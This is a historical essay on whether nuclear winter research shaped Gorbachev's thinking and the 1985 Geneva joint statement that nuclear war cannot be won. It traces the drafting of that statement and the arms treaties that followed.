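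The group called itself the Committee of Soviet Scientists for the Defence of Peace Against the Nuclear Threat. Its chairman was Yevgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and a vice-president of the Academy. His deputies were Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Space Research Institute; Sergei Kapitsa, who presented a weekly science programme on Soviet television; and Andrei Kokoshin, an engineer turned military historian. All four spoke fluent English, and Velikhov wore a Princeton tie to welcome von Hippel.

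Accounts differ on how independent the committee was. Von Hippel says that the group organised itself. The historian Vladislav Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, writes that the Soviet leadership set it up to expand controlled contacts with Western campaigners for a nuclear freeze. In Spencer's *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997*, Velikhov said that he founded it because some American groups did not want to deal with the official Academy. These accounts are compatible, since a senior Soviet official could hardly have run such a committee without permission.

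Velikhov was also behind the Soviet research on nuclear winter, according to the CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), a secret assessment by several American intelligence agencies. In April 1983 the TTAPS group presented its findings to other scientists at a review meeting in Boston, and the CIA thought Soviet researchers probably got their basic data there. By August, Aleksandrov and Stenchikov had finished their own study and printed it in English for a conference at Erice in Italy. The CIA thought such work would normally take years in the Soviet Union, where computers were slow and even computer paper was scarce, and it credited Velikhov with finding the resources.

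Aleksandrov was a mathematician whose superiors had moved him into climate research in the 1970s. He first went to the United States to study climate models in 1978, and he brought home two versions of an American model from his visits. Simulating one year of climate with a simplified version took about 40 hours on his Soviet computer. He estimated that an American Cray-1 could have done it in about eight minutes.

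Soviet scientists also took part in the public launch. Kapitsa commented from Moscow on American television programmes about nuclear winter in October 1983, and a satellite link connected scientists in Moscow with the Washington conference. Kapitsa pointed out that Lord Byron had described something similar in "Darkness", a poem he wrote in the cold summer after the Tambora eruption, in which the Sun goes out and morning comes without bringing day.

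By the end of 1984, Velikhov was saying that he had personally briefed three of the most powerful men in the country on nuclear winter: Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko, Defence Minister Dmitry Ustinov, and Nikolai Ogarkov, until recently chief of the General Staff. If this is true, the theory had reached the top of the Soviet government about a year before Gorbachev met Reagan in Geneva. But Ustinov died in December 1984 and Gromyko left the Foreign Ministry in July 1985, so none of the three still held the same post by the time of the meeting.

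### How Velikhov came to advise Gorbachev

Velikhov told Spencer that he had been advising Soviet leaders on nuclear arms since Brezhnev's time. One of his first tasks was to review a Soviet proposal for a missile shield in space, and his criticisms helped end it in 1979. He was also on good terms with Yuri Andropov, who became leader in November 1982 and brought Gorbachev into the inner circle of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee.

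The Americans knew little of this. In *Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2019), von Hippel recalls that he and his colleagues had never heard of Gorbachev, and that they learned only after he became leader in March 1985 that Velikhov and Sagdeev were advising him. Zubok says that Gorbachev brought the two into his inner group of advisers after Geneva. They had probably advised him on particular questions before then, especially missile defence.

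The scientists' advice can be traced into policy on several of these questions. In August 1983 Andropov announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing anti-satellite weapons, after Velikhov had discussed the idea with Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior general. In 1984 a group under Sagdeev and Kokoshin recommended cheap countermeasures to SDI instead of a Soviet copy. Gorbachev called missile defence "sheer fantasy" in an interview with *Time* in September 1985, and over the next two years he phased out most of the similar Soviet programmes he had inherited.

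The scientists could also act ahead of Gorbachev. He stopped Soviet nuclear tests in the summer of 1985, and officials in Washington suggested that the Soviets might be cheating. That October, Velikhov proposed to von Hippel that a private Western group could verify the halt. American seismologists had instruments near the Soviet test site by July 1986, before the Politburo had agreed. Its hard-liners objected. By von Hippel's account, Gorbachev then suggested privately that the project should not go ahead, and Velikhov told him that the Americans were already there.

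Velikhov therefore had the access and the nerve to raise nuclear winter with Gorbachev. It is harder to trace whether it changed Gorbachev's mind because, unlike a proposal to install seismometers, a climate forecast does not require one particular decision.

Velikhov's opposition to nuclear weapons also had other sources. He told Spencer about a 1981 meeting with the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, the Vatican's scientific academy, where scientists from many countries concluded that the only solution was to eliminate the weapons. In a late 1986 interview, the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Evgeny Velikhov, 1986* (1986), he was asked whether this was practical. He replied that any use of nuclear weapons was suicidal, and said he had learned this from talking to American colleagues and from helping to clean up after the Chernobyl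 nuclear power station exploded that April. Edward Teller had once told him that a shower would take care of radioactive fallout, and Velikhov now knew how wrong that was. He was the main promoter of Soviet nuclear winter research, but he did not mention the climate in this answer.

### Whether the Soviet work was propaganda

The CIA assessment described a large, well-coordinated propaganda campaign aimed mainly at scientists abroad. The analysts thought it was meant to get those scientists to persuade Western voters, and eventually Western leaders, that the American arsenal was already too big. Six months later, Leon Goure examined the same subject for the Defense Nuclear Agency in *Soviet Exploitation of the "Nuclear Winter" Hypothesis* (Goure, 1985). He used only open Soviet sources, so he could see what Soviet scientists published but not what their leaders believed.

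As evidence, the CIA noted that a small group of computer scientists with little training in climate was doing the research, while the state weather service, the natural place for it, had mostly stayed out. It also reported that Soviet scientists admitted in private that their work contained errors that exaggerated the cooling, but repeated the official line in public. At scientific meetings, they urged Western colleagues to model wars of about 20,000 megatons, four times the TTAPS baseline. Nobody in Moscow had approved experiments with large fires, which might have reduced the uncertainty.

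In October 1985, a month before the Geneva summit, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published *A Soviet view of nuclear winter*. The article claimed that international research pointed to a "unanimous conclusion" that the world was too small for nuclear war. The research was not unanimous about the climate, since some American models had already shown milder cooling than TTAPS. The article also argued that people should plan for the worst case. That can be sensible when a mistake would be so disastrous, but it does not make the worst case the most likely.

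The charge convincingly describes how Moscow used nuclear winter, but it does not show that the theory was false or that Moscow invented it. According to the CIA's analysts, the Soviet research came almost entirely from American ideas, data and models. Crutzen and Birks, the TTAPS group and the Livermore weapons laboratory had done their work without Soviet help. The analysts said they would not judge the science, but they wrote that early American studies had "grossly exaggerated" the effects of smoke from burning cities. The TTAPS group's 1990 revision did not support that claim.

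The Soviet work is also less valuable as confirmation because the Soviet team ran an American model with American smoke estimates, and so was likely to get results similar to the American ones. When Gorbachev later spoke of models by Russian and American scientists, the two studies were much less independent than they sounded.

The campaign does not show what Soviet leaders thought, because a government can make propaganda out of something it believes. The CIA's analysts admitted that they did not know, but guessed that the leaders expected a nuclear war to bring cold and darkness to some regions, not to end life on Earth. They had seen no significant interest from the Soviet military. They suggested that a large increase in civil defence food stocks would be one sign of real concern, because survivors might have to go a year without a harvest.

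The analysts also noticed that Soviet planners might have more to fear than American ones, because prevailing winds could carry smoke from the United States and Europe to the Soviet Union sooner than they carried Soviet smoke to America. Still, the analysts did not expect the prospect of nuclear winter alone to change Soviet weapons policy, because the science was not yet convincing enough and Soviet leaders could see that Washington was not changing its own weapons programmes in response.

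After the first day of talks in Moscow in 1983, von Hippel and his delegation also feared that their hosts were using them for propaganda, but he came to believe that Velikhov sincerely wanted to reduce the danger of war. When Soviet scientists and von Hippel's colleagues planned a joint journal on arms control, the Soviet side proposed that the American editors should be able to veto any article it submitted, so that nobody in Moscow could force it to publish propaganda. The proposal is better evidence about the scientists around Sagdeev than about Aleksandrov's group, but it shows that some Soviet scientists were trying to resist the pressure.

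### How the regime treated nuclear winter at home

However, Paul Rubinson found in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter* (2014) that the Soviet government refused to tell its own citizens about the possibility of nuclear winter. People who learned of it anyway took the secrecy as further proof that the government did not care about them. The Soviet part of Rubinson's study draws mostly on private collections, according to Knoblauch.

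The activist Vladimir Brodsky and his Moscow Trust Group held demonstrations to publicise the danger. Brodsky was tried for "aggravated hooliganism" and went to prison. He was still there when International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, a movement led jointly by American and Soviet doctors, received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. Rubinson argues that the regime became alarmed because Brodsky and others were using nuclear winter against Soviet policy as well as American.

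This supports the CIA's view that Moscow wanted the theory mainly for foreign audiences. It also counts somewhat against the idea that nuclear winter was already guiding Gorbachev's policy in 1985, since he was in power for most of that year while Brodsky was in prison. But a new leader does not control every prosecution, and Soviet officials were secretive about most dangers. According to Zubok, serious public debate about nuclear dangers began in the Soviet media after Chernobyl.

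Rubinson counts Gorbachev among the leaders who listened. Knoblauch is more cautious about the effect on policy, saying the theory may have given Gorbachev further reasons to reduce his military commitments and help a weak economy.

### What Gorbachev said afterwards

Gorbachev's remark to Hertsgaard appears in Salon's *Mikhail Gorbachev explains what's rotten in Russia*. Gorbachev was in New York in September 2000 for a forum he had founded, and by then he also led an international environmental organisation. Hertsgaard asked whether the world needed to act as daringly against environmental damage as Gorbachev had against the arms race. Gorbachev replied that Russian and American models had shown that nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter "extremely destructive to all life on Earth", and that knowing this had been a great stimulus to "people of honor and morality" to act.

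Gorbachev brought up nuclear winter himself and shared the credit with American scientists, which did not make him look more original. But he had been asked about nuclear weapons and the environment, so nuclear winter was an obvious thing to mention. He did not say when he had heard of it or which of his decisions it had affected. People also tend to remember their motives as better than they were, and his answer described him as a man of honour.

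An earlier interview is more useful because it was about nuclear weapons rather than the environment. Zubok quotes Gorbachev telling the Russian scientist Yuri Smirnov in August 1994 how it felt to take control of the Soviet nuclear forces. Gorbachev said there was no great drama because he already knew how much destructive power the country had accumulated. He said a thousandth of it could destroy every living thing, "and I knew the report on 'nuclear winter.'" If he remembered correctly, he had heard of nuclear winter by March 1985, eight months before Geneva.

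In the same interview, Gorbachev said his reformist colleagues in the Politburo had seemed to know all the figures and "the conclusions of the scientists". Yet some of them were in a state of shock when they began to receive the secret nuclear papers, because having to sign such papers oneself was "quite a different matter". Zubok thinks Gorbachev felt a similar revulsion when he understood his own responsibility for the weapons. By this account, this responsibility affected the new leaders more than any scientific report.

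The claim about a thousandth of the arsenals probably did not come from climate research either. The two superpowers together had roughly 10,000 megatons, so a thousandth would be about 10 megatons. The smallest war in which TTAPS found months of freezing weather was ten times larger, and even that war did not kill everything. Gorbachev seems to have combined nuclear winter with the older and simpler idea that the superpowers had far more weapons than they needed to destroy each other.

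The same figure comes up in PBS's *Mikhail Gorbachev*, an interview from April 2001, seven months after the one with Hertsgaard. Gorbachev recalled showing Margaret Thatcher a diagram with 1,000 small squares when they met in December 1984. Each square stood for a thousandth of the world's nuclear weapons, supposedly enough to destroy life on Earth. The interviewer had asked about the Soviet economy, and Gorbachev's answer covered the lack of freedom, outdated technology and a government that could launch satellites but needed a commission to deal with a shortage of women's tights. He also called the nuclear danger the most important question for human survival, but he did not mention nuclear winter. The motives he recalled seem to have depended partly on the interviewer's question.

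Two people who worked with Soviet leaders or their scientists give only indirect support for the idea that nuclear winter influenced Gorbachev. The Soviet adviser Georgy Arbatov, who attended the Geneva summit as an expert, appears to be the speaker in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, although the transcript gives a different first name. The speaker lists nuclear winter, along with doctors' warnings that medicine would be helpless, among the new ideas that left Reagan no choice but to sign the joint statement. This is evidence of what a Soviet adviser thought had moved the American side. Von Hippel believes the American freeze movement influenced Gorbachev by showing him and his advisers that the arms industry faced real opposition in the United States.

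### What he said at the time

Statements from 1984 to 1986 are better evidence of Gorbachev's motives than interviews from after he left office. The table shows the reasons he gave on six occasions. All the records were made at the time except his 2001 account of his conversation with Thatcher.

| Date | Occasion | What he argued |
|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | Meeting with Margaret Thatcher | The world's arsenals could destroy life 1,000 times over |
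| September 1985 | Interview in *Time* | Missile defence is a fantasy but could speed up the arms race |
| March 1986 | Politburo meeting | Washington is using fear of SDI to exhaust the Soviet Union |
| May 1986 | Speech to Soviet diplomats | Nobody can win a world war or the arms race |
| Summer 1986 | Conversation with Richard Nixon | A country gains nothing by arming against a weaker nuclear power |
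| Autumn 1986 | Preparation for the Reykjavik summit | Another round of the arms race would be more than the country could bear |

None of these arguments depends on a change in the climate, so Gorbachev could make his case without nuclear winter. But historians and participants chose which passages to quote, and he spoke about nuclear weapons on many other occasions, so he may have used nuclear winter as an argument elsewhere.

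According to an unconfirmed story, Gorbachev mentioned Sagan by name to Reagan at a summit. *Reagan-Gorbachev Meetings in Geneva* (Matlock, 1985) records nine conversations from 19 and 20 November, including the private meetings and both dinners. The remark should appear there if Gorbachev made it in one of those conversations. A remark at a later summit could not help explain the 1985 statement.

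On 15 January 1986, two months after Geneva, Gorbachev made his most ambitious proposal, to eliminate all nuclear weapons in three stages by 2000. A leader who feared nuclear winter might well propose this, since it goes further than Sagan's call for cuts of more than 90 percent.

But Zubok traces the plan to Akhromeyev, by then chief of the General Staff, and Georgy Kornienko, the first deputy foreign minister, not to the scientists. The two men prepared it without the rest of the arms control officials. They and other arms control professionals thought that the United States needed nuclear weapons to protect its interests around the world and the Soviet Union did not. The Soviet Union also had more conventional forces in Europe, as Gorbachev admitted the following year. On this reasoning, a world without nuclear weapons would have benefited Moscow even if nuclear war could not cause a nuclear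 winter.

Gorbachev had his own reasons for approving the plan, and they may have been more idealistic. Over the next two years he defended abolition so energetically that he surprised his allies and annoyed Thatcher. But he still relied on retaliation. After the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, he told the Politburo that it must do everything to make a Soviet retaliatory strike inevitable, and that it should not change defence spending.

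### The other explanations

Soviet leaders did not need nuclear winter to conclude that nobody could win a nuclear war. According to Zubok, the Politburo had agreed on this since the 1970s, and the leaders before Gorbachev said it repeatedly in public from the early 1980s. The guidelines for the Soviet delegation at Geneva described a joint statement to that effect as the most the delegation could hope to get from Reagan. Although earlier leaders believed nuclear war was unwinnable, they kept building weapons while they negotiated over them, because the German invasion of 1941 had left them determined never again to be caught unprepared. The belief therefore does not explain why Gorbachev went further than they did.

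Gorbachev's own attitude was more cautious than the official one. During an exercise that simulated an American attack, he refused to press the button "even for training purposes". In February 1987 the American scientist Jerome Wiesner asked him how many nuclear weapons it would take to deter him, and von Hippel remembers the answer as "one". Nuclear winter could add little to his caution, since the prospect of a single bomb in retaliation was already enough to deter him.

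The economy better explains why Gorbachev went further. He wanted to reform the country and raise living standards, and Zubok argues that trying to keep up with American weapons had blocked earlier attempts. Before Reykjavik, Gorbachev warned his colleagues that they were "at the limit of our capabilities" and would lose a new arms race. This explains why he wanted agreements soon and was prepared to make larger cuts than the Americans. It does not fully explain why he wanted to abolish nuclear weapons rather than limit them. Zubok places the most serious budget pressures later, at the end of 1988, and credits Gorbachev's idealism for much of his urge to disarm.

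SDI had a more mixed effect, because fear of it gave Gorbachev a reason to negotiate but also blocked agreements. At Geneva, he still could not tell whether it was a fantasy, a bargaining tactic or part of a plan for a first strike. Soviet designers estimated that their countermeasures would cost only a tenth as much as the American programme, and Velikhov later dismissed the idea that SDI had ruined the Soviet economy. But he told Spencer that the party leadership and the defence and foreign ministries believed the Americans would manage to build it, and that he could not outweigh their influence on Gorbachev. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev would not accept deep cuts unless Reagan limited work on SDI, and the talks collapsed.

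Chernobyl changed Gorbachev's thinking more visibly than any climate study. Soviet officials saw how many troops and how much money it took to deal with one damaged reactor, and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze said the accident "tore the blindfold from our eyes". But it happened in April 1986, five months after Geneva and three months after the proposal to abolish nuclear weapons, so it can explain only what came later.

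Gorbachev came closest to Sagan's argument that summer, when he told Nixon that a country would gain no advantage even if it kept arming while its rival did nothing. The weaker side, he said, could explode all its weapons on its own territory, which would be suicide and "a slow killing for the adversary". But in Gorbachev's version, unlike Sagan's, the weaker side causes the harm deliberately, and Zubok writes that Gorbachev drew the argument from Chernobyl.

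Nuclear winter probably mattered most to Gorbachev as support for his wider idea of "new thinking". He argued that in the nuclear age all countries depended on one another, and that none could be safe by making its rivals less safe. Smoke that crossed every border illustrated this well, and Gorbachev, who had grown up in a farming family and watched dust storms ruin wheat fields, could easily understand it. But some Soviet officials and analysts had begun to write about interdependence in 1982 and 1983, mostly before anyone had heard of TTAPS, so nuclear winter gave them a new argument for an idea they already had.

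## The 1985 Geneva statement and what followed from it

Both sides went to Geneva with fairly low expectations, and the summit produced no major treaty. Reagan and Gorbachev did issue a joint statement on the morning of 21 November 1985, after two days of talks. Much of it covers subjects such as student exchanges, air routes and fusion research. The famous sentence saying that nuclear war cannot be won is in a short paragraph headed "Security".

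### What the two leaders agreed to

The full text is in The American Presidency Project's *Joint Soviet-United States Statement on the Summit Meeting in Geneva* (1985). The security paragraph has three sentences:

1. The two sides, "conscious of the special responsibility" they have for peace, agree that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The first half of this is a judgement about what would happen in a war, and the second is a rule. The rule does not forbid either side to own nuclear weapons, to threaten their use or to plan for a war.
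2. Any conflict between the two countries could have "catastrophic consequences", so they stress the importance of preventing any war between them, "whether nuclear or conventional". This covers only a war between the superpowers. Soviet troops were fighting in Afghanistan at the time, and the sentence did not apply to them.
3. "They will not seek to achieve military superiority." This is the paragraph's only promise about what either side would do in future, and it gives no definition of superiority and no way to measure it.

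The statement was not legally binding. Because it was not a treaty, the US Senate did not vote on it, and neither side had to scrap weapons or admit inspectors.

In the next paragraph, the leaders agreed to speed up the arms talks and named two areas of common ground: "the principle of 50% reductions" in nuclear arms, "appropriately applied", and an interim agreement on intermediate-range missiles. The phrase "appropriately applied" hid a serious disagreement. According to an American memorandum in the Reagan Library's *Geneva Summit Records* (2026), Richard Perle asked the Soviet negotiators to accept 50 percent cuts that would bring both sides to equal ceilings on "specific, comparable categories" of weapons. Viktor Karpov replied that 50 percent meant nothing until the two sides agreed what it applied to.

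Karpov's argument had merit. Based on each country's 1985 warhead total and the share it kept on land in 1980, halving only land-based strategic warheads would have removed about 3,750 Soviet warheads and about 1,440 American ones. Halving only the warheads on submarines would have removed about 3,000 American warheads and about 1,000 Soviet ones.

### How the sentence got into the statement

At earlier summits, diplomats had usually agreed on most of the final text before the leaders met. There was no draft at Geneva because the Americans had objected to preparing one. At the last formal session, on the afternoon of 20 November, the leaders still had not decided whether to issue a joint statement.

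According to the American record of that session, which is kept at the Reagan Library, Reagan read a text that he hoped both sides could adopt. The text dealt with the arms talks and did not include the sentence about nuclear war. George Shultz then listed five possibilities, from a full joint document to separate statements at different sites. Gorbachev said that the Soviet side had originally wanted a communiqué and had dropped the idea when the Americans seemed uninterested, but was willing to have one now. He had just said that claiming progress in the talks would distort the truth. Reagan and Gorbachev left the problem to their foreign ministers.

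In *Cold War*, an excerpt from his memoirs, Shultz describes the night that followed. He put Rozanne Ridgway, the assistant secretary of state for European affairs, in charge of a drafting team that included Perle. Some officials who had attacked the idea of a joint statement back in Washington now wanted to stay up all night writing it. While the leaders were having coffee after dinner, Ridgway telephoned to say that the Soviet negotiators would not agree to cultural exchanges unless they got their terms on a civil aviation agreement. Shultz blamed Georgy Kornienko and confronted him in front of both leaders. The American interpreter heard Gorbachev tell Kornienko that "we don't go back on our agreements".

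According to the record of the evening from the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, Gorbachev suggested that everyone keep working. Shultz replied that the Americans would work all night, and that if the two sides could not agree, there would be no agreement. Gorbachev then said he had told his people to get their act together. Talks resumed at midnight and ended at about six.

The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, in the State Department's official documentary history, names Ridgway and the Soviet diplomat Aleksandr Bessmertnykh as the negotiators of the text and says that its editors found no formal memorandum of their conversation. The best evidence of who proposed the sentence is therefore a set of marked-up drafts in the files of Robert Linhard, an air force colonel on the American team.

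One of these drafts had the two sides treat nuclear war as "inadmissible" in all their dealings with each other and agree that such a war has no winner and must never be "unleashed". A handwritten note on a copy seems to read "US attempts to work from Sov text". On that copy, someone crossed out the wording about nuclear war and wrote in the sentence from Reagan's 1982 radio address. Most likely, the Soviet side proposed the paragraph and the idea, and the Americans replaced the key words with Reagan's. This fits Shultz's recollection that the sentence came "right out of an earlier Reagan speech".

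The Americans also changed the substance of the Soviet draft. They removed the premise that nuclear war is "inadmissible", perhaps because NATO still relied on the threat to use nuclear weapons first. They also removed a promise not to infringe on the other side's "legitimate security interests in some other way", which Moscow could have used against SDI or almost any other American policy. The promise not to seek superiority stayed in the final text, but without the opening word "Accordingly", which had made it a consequence of the need to prevent war.

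The Soviet Union worded the statement differently for its own public. On 27 November, the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, passed a resolution that described the leaders as agreeing that nuclear war "must never be unleashed" and can have no winners. JPRS, an American government translation service, published the resolution in its *Worldwide Report* (1985). "Unleashed" differs slightly in meaning from "fought", the word used in the joint statement. A state that retaliates is fighting a nuclear war, but it could say that the other side unleashed it.

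The known arguments were about the statement as a whole, and there is no sign that anyone in Geneva resisted the sentence itself. Caspar Weinberger had opposed the meeting and tried to sabotage it, according to a recollection, apparently Shultz's, in The Foreign Service Journal (2016). But Reagan had been using the sentence for more than three years, so including it required no new concession from his side.

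Gorbachev had hoped that Reagan would also recommit to SALT II, an arms treaty that the Senate had never ratified, and to a strict reading of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which would have stopped most work on SDI. He got neither, according to the National Security Archive (2005), and at home he stressed the sentence about nuclear war and played down the quarrel over SDI. The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Scores Clear Victory as Soviets OK Acceleration of Arms Talks* reported that even some American officials were astonished that he had signed a statement that did not mention SDI. Kornienko replied that the Soviets "did all the giving" when Shultz told him that the text was the product of give and take.

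### Whether anyone mentioned nuclear winter

Nuclear winter does not appear in the joint statement, the American record of the final session or the National Security Archive's summaries of the other conversations. Summaries can leave out passing remarks, so someone may have mentioned it. But when the leaders discussed why they had to avoid war, they gave other reasons, and nuclear winter should have come up then if it had been an important reason for the agreement.

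In his first private meeting with Reagan, Gorbachev spoke of the "fear of mutual destruction" and of young people wondering whether they would live. He said the two leaders needed to find a "formula" on war and peace that would help solve other problems. He then told Reagan that the Soviet Academy of Sciences, whose researchers had worked on nuclear winter, expected a major earthquake in California and Nevada within three years. At dinner that evening, Reagan said that an attack by aliens arriving on Halley's Comet would unite the peoples of the world.

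The joint statement applies the phrase "catastrophic consequences" to any conflict between the two countries, even a conventional one, so this phrase is not a hidden reference to the climate either. Gorbachev had used nearly the same words in his first letter to Reagan, in March 1985, writing that nuclear war would have catastrophic consequences "for both sides".

The closest link between nuclear winter and the statement is a speech by Velikhov, who had helped the Soviet delegation in Geneva. Six days after the summit, he told the Supreme Soviet that Americans who hoped for an effective first strike would not get one by modernising their weapons. He argued that Soviet forces were too strong, especially given "the latest scientific research into the global consequences of a nuclear conflict". He was briefly making Sagan's point that a first strike would be self-defeating, without using the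 term "nuclear winter". The speech shows that someone close to the talks had the argument in mind, but Velikhov used it to support a case he had already made on military grounds.

The fourth link in the account, from nuclear winter to the statement, is therefore very weak. Reagan's sentence was older than the theory, the Soviet leadership had held the same view since the 1970s, and the surviving records show the two sides combining these positions without drawing on climate science.

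### Reykjavik and the treaties

The European Leadership Network, a group that works on European security, argues in *A nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought* that the sentence "paved the way" for treaties that greatly reduced nuclear arsenals. Duke Today's *The Geneva Cold War Summit* (2015) goes further, describing the statement as signalling the end of the nuclear arms race. The treaties did follow, but slowly, and the intervening steps show that they depended little on the sentence.

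After Geneva, momentum on arms control "had all but disappeared", according to the National Security Archive. Gorbachev's January 1986 proposal to abolish nuclear weapons surprised officials in Washington, who argued over it for more than a month. Reagan's eventual reply dealt only with the first part of the proposal, but he liked its aim. According to Shultz's account, quoted by Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026), Reagan asked, "Why wait until the end of the century for a world without nuclear weapons?" and recalled that he had said the same to Gorbachev privately in Geneva.

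Thomas Simons, a State Department official who worked on both summits, said in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Thomas Simons, 1986* (1986) that Gorbachev had agreed in Geneva to visit Washington in 1986. Gorbachev apparently had not realised that his colleagues in Moscow would expect a guaranteed arms agreement before he went. He proposed meeting in a third country, where he could negotiate without that guarantee, and the two leaders met in Reykjavik, Iceland, in October.

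The joint commitment to 50 percent cuts had meanwhile eroded, and Simons recalled that the figure under negotiation had dropped into the 30s. Before Reykjavik, Gorbachev's aide Anatoly Chernyaev told him that the official proposals were too timid to stun Reagan, and advised him to start with strategic weapons and renew the 50 percent offer, according to a book from the Hoover Press. Gorbachev did renew it, which Simons called a very pleasant surprise. But in an unpleasant surprise, he again made an agreement on intermediate-range missiles depend on everything else, including limits on SDI. Reagan refused the limits, and the summit ended without an agreement.

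Gorbachev removed the obstacle in February 1987, when he decided to negotiate on intermediate-range missiles separately. He and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington that December. It banned a whole class of missiles, and by 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846. It was the first arms treaty to let each side's inspectors watch the other destroy its missiles. But both countries could keep the nuclear material from the warheads, and the treaty did not limit their strategic arsenals.

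The United States and the Soviet Union did not sign the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) until July 1991. Its ceiling of 6,000 warheads was the number Gorbachev had proposed in 1985, although the treaty counted different weapons towards the limit than his proposal had.

| Treaty | Signed | Limit for each side | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF | December 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The United States withdrew in August 2019 |
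| START | July 1991 | 6,000 counted warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Expired in December 2009 |
| New START | April 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Expired in February 2026 |

START's limit of 6,000 strategic warheads meant a cut from 1985 levels of about half for the United States and two fifths for the Soviet Union. The real cuts were smaller because the treaty counted some bombers as carrying one warhead, however many bombs they could hold. The world total fell much further, from more than 60,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000 now. Much of that fall came after 1991, when both sides withdrew thousands of short-range weapons without a treaty and the Soviet Union broke up.

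The limits do not suggest that the negotiators were trying to prevent nuclear winter. Two arsenals of 6,000 warheads come to 12,000, six times the top of Sagan's range for the threshold. Even under New START, the two countries could deploy a total of 3,100.

### What the sentence caused and what only came after it

Even if the Geneva statement had not said that nuclear war cannot be won, the leaders would still have agreed to meet again, since they had settled that by the lake on the first afternoon, more than a day before Ridgway's team began its night's work. The statement would also still have included the principle of 50 percent cuts and the reference to an interim agreement on intermediate-range missiles, which Shultz took as the first sign that Moscow might let those missiles be dealt with separately. These passages led much more directly to the treaties than the sentence about nuclear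 war did, but even they did not prevent a year of stalemate.

The sentence could still have helped indirectly. Gorbachev had failed to move Reagan on SDI and needed something to show for the trip. The Supreme Soviet called the agreement that nuclear war must never happen "extremely important", and a leader with a success to report can more easily defend another round of talks. Shultz also remembered Reagan and Gorbachev citing the sentence "again and again" at later meetings, and called the statement the start of the reduction in nuclear weapons. The two leaders repeated it in Washington in 1987 (Los Angeles Times, *Bilateral Post-Summit Statement*) and in Moscow in 1988, where they called it their "solemn conviction" (Alpha History).

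The sentence may therefore have made the process a little easier to sustain. The case that it led to the treaties is much weaker, because the decisions that produced them have better explanations. Gorbachev dropped his condition on intermediate-range missiles after seeing Reagan refuse to give way on SDI, and he wanted to reduce the cost of the arms race. Oral histories that the association ADST collected from diplomats link the INF Treaty to Reykjavik, where neither leader got what he wanted but each learned how far the other would go.

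### What did not change

The promise not to seek superiority came under strain within a week, and each side could claim to be keeping it while accusing the other of breaking it. Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, told the Supreme Soviet that the American commitment was "as yet only words" and that Soviet forces would keep improving their combat readiness. Gorbachev told the same session that a missile shield could create the illusion that the United States could strike first and block the reply. Reagan had assured him in Geneva that SDI would never support a first strike. Gorbachev said that if the Americans went ahead, the Soviet Union would make its own weapons more accurate and powerful.

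*Negotiating Primacy* makes a strong case that the United States kept seeking an advantage, including through arms control. It argues that Washington used the language of stability to press for cuts in the large land-based missiles on which Moscow relied, while START left accurate American weapons relatively unconstrained. On this reading, the reductions were real but also helped shift the nuclear balance towards the United States. Moscow pursued its own interests too, seeking limits on the technologies in which the Americans led. Both sides treated the talks as a competition despite the promise they had made in 1985.

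Neither country gave up its war plans. NSDD-13, under which the United States "must prevail", remained in force while Reagan and Gorbachev repeated that nobody could win a nuclear war. Even if prevailing meant only denying Moscow a victory, the directive's provision for a long nuclear war is hard to reconcile with the principle that nuclear war must never be fought.

President Bill Clinton reportedly dropped the aim of prevailing in a nuclear war in November 1997, in Presidential Decision Directive 60 (PDD-60). The text is still secret, so the evidence comes from officials who described it. Robert Bell, who handled defence policy on Clinton's National Security Council staff, told reporters that December that the new guidance removed language about fighting a nuclear war successfully or prevailing in one. The directive reportedly kept options for striking Russian nuclear forces and leaders.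 If Bell's description was accurate, the change came twelve years after the Geneva statement and almost six years after the Soviet Union dissolved, and the end of the Cold War explains it better than the statement does.

### The sentence since 2021

Presidents Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed the sentence in Geneva in June 2021, as the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, notes. Putin also reaffirmed it with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. On 3 January 2022, the five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) issued it together for the first time.

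Fifty-two days later, Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Putin warned that any country that interfered would face consequences it had never seen in its history, and within days he ordered Russia's nuclear forces to higher readiness. In February 2023 he suspended Russia's participation in New START. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor, leaving no treaty limits on Russian or American strategic forces.

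These events are the best evidence for the view that such declarations are empty. A more serious criticism is that Putin did not strictly violate the statement. A leader can believe that nobody would win a nuclear war and still threaten one, because he expects his opponents to believe the same and back down. Deterrence has always worked this way. The statement rules out nuclear war but not threats of it, so it did little to protect a country without nuclear weapons from a neighbour that had them.

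Still, governments have acted as though the wording of such statements matters. In Geneva, the Americans removed "inadmissible" from the Soviet draft. At the 1988 Moscow summit, the Soviet side proposed a passage on peaceful coexistence that Reagan at first liked. According to the record at the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, Eduard Shevardnadze complained that American negotiators rejected both the original and a compromise. The negotiators presumably expected Moscow to quote the words back at them later.

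The main argument for declarations is that they give other people a standard to invoke. In *What is the Reagan-Gorbachev Formula?*, the European Leadership Network calls the sentence that nuclear war cannot be won a valuable confidence-building measure and a clear message to the public. The sentence can work as a standard only if governments care about being accused of breaking it. Soviet speakers almost immediately invoked the statement's promise not to seek military superiority against SDI, but Reagan continued the programme.

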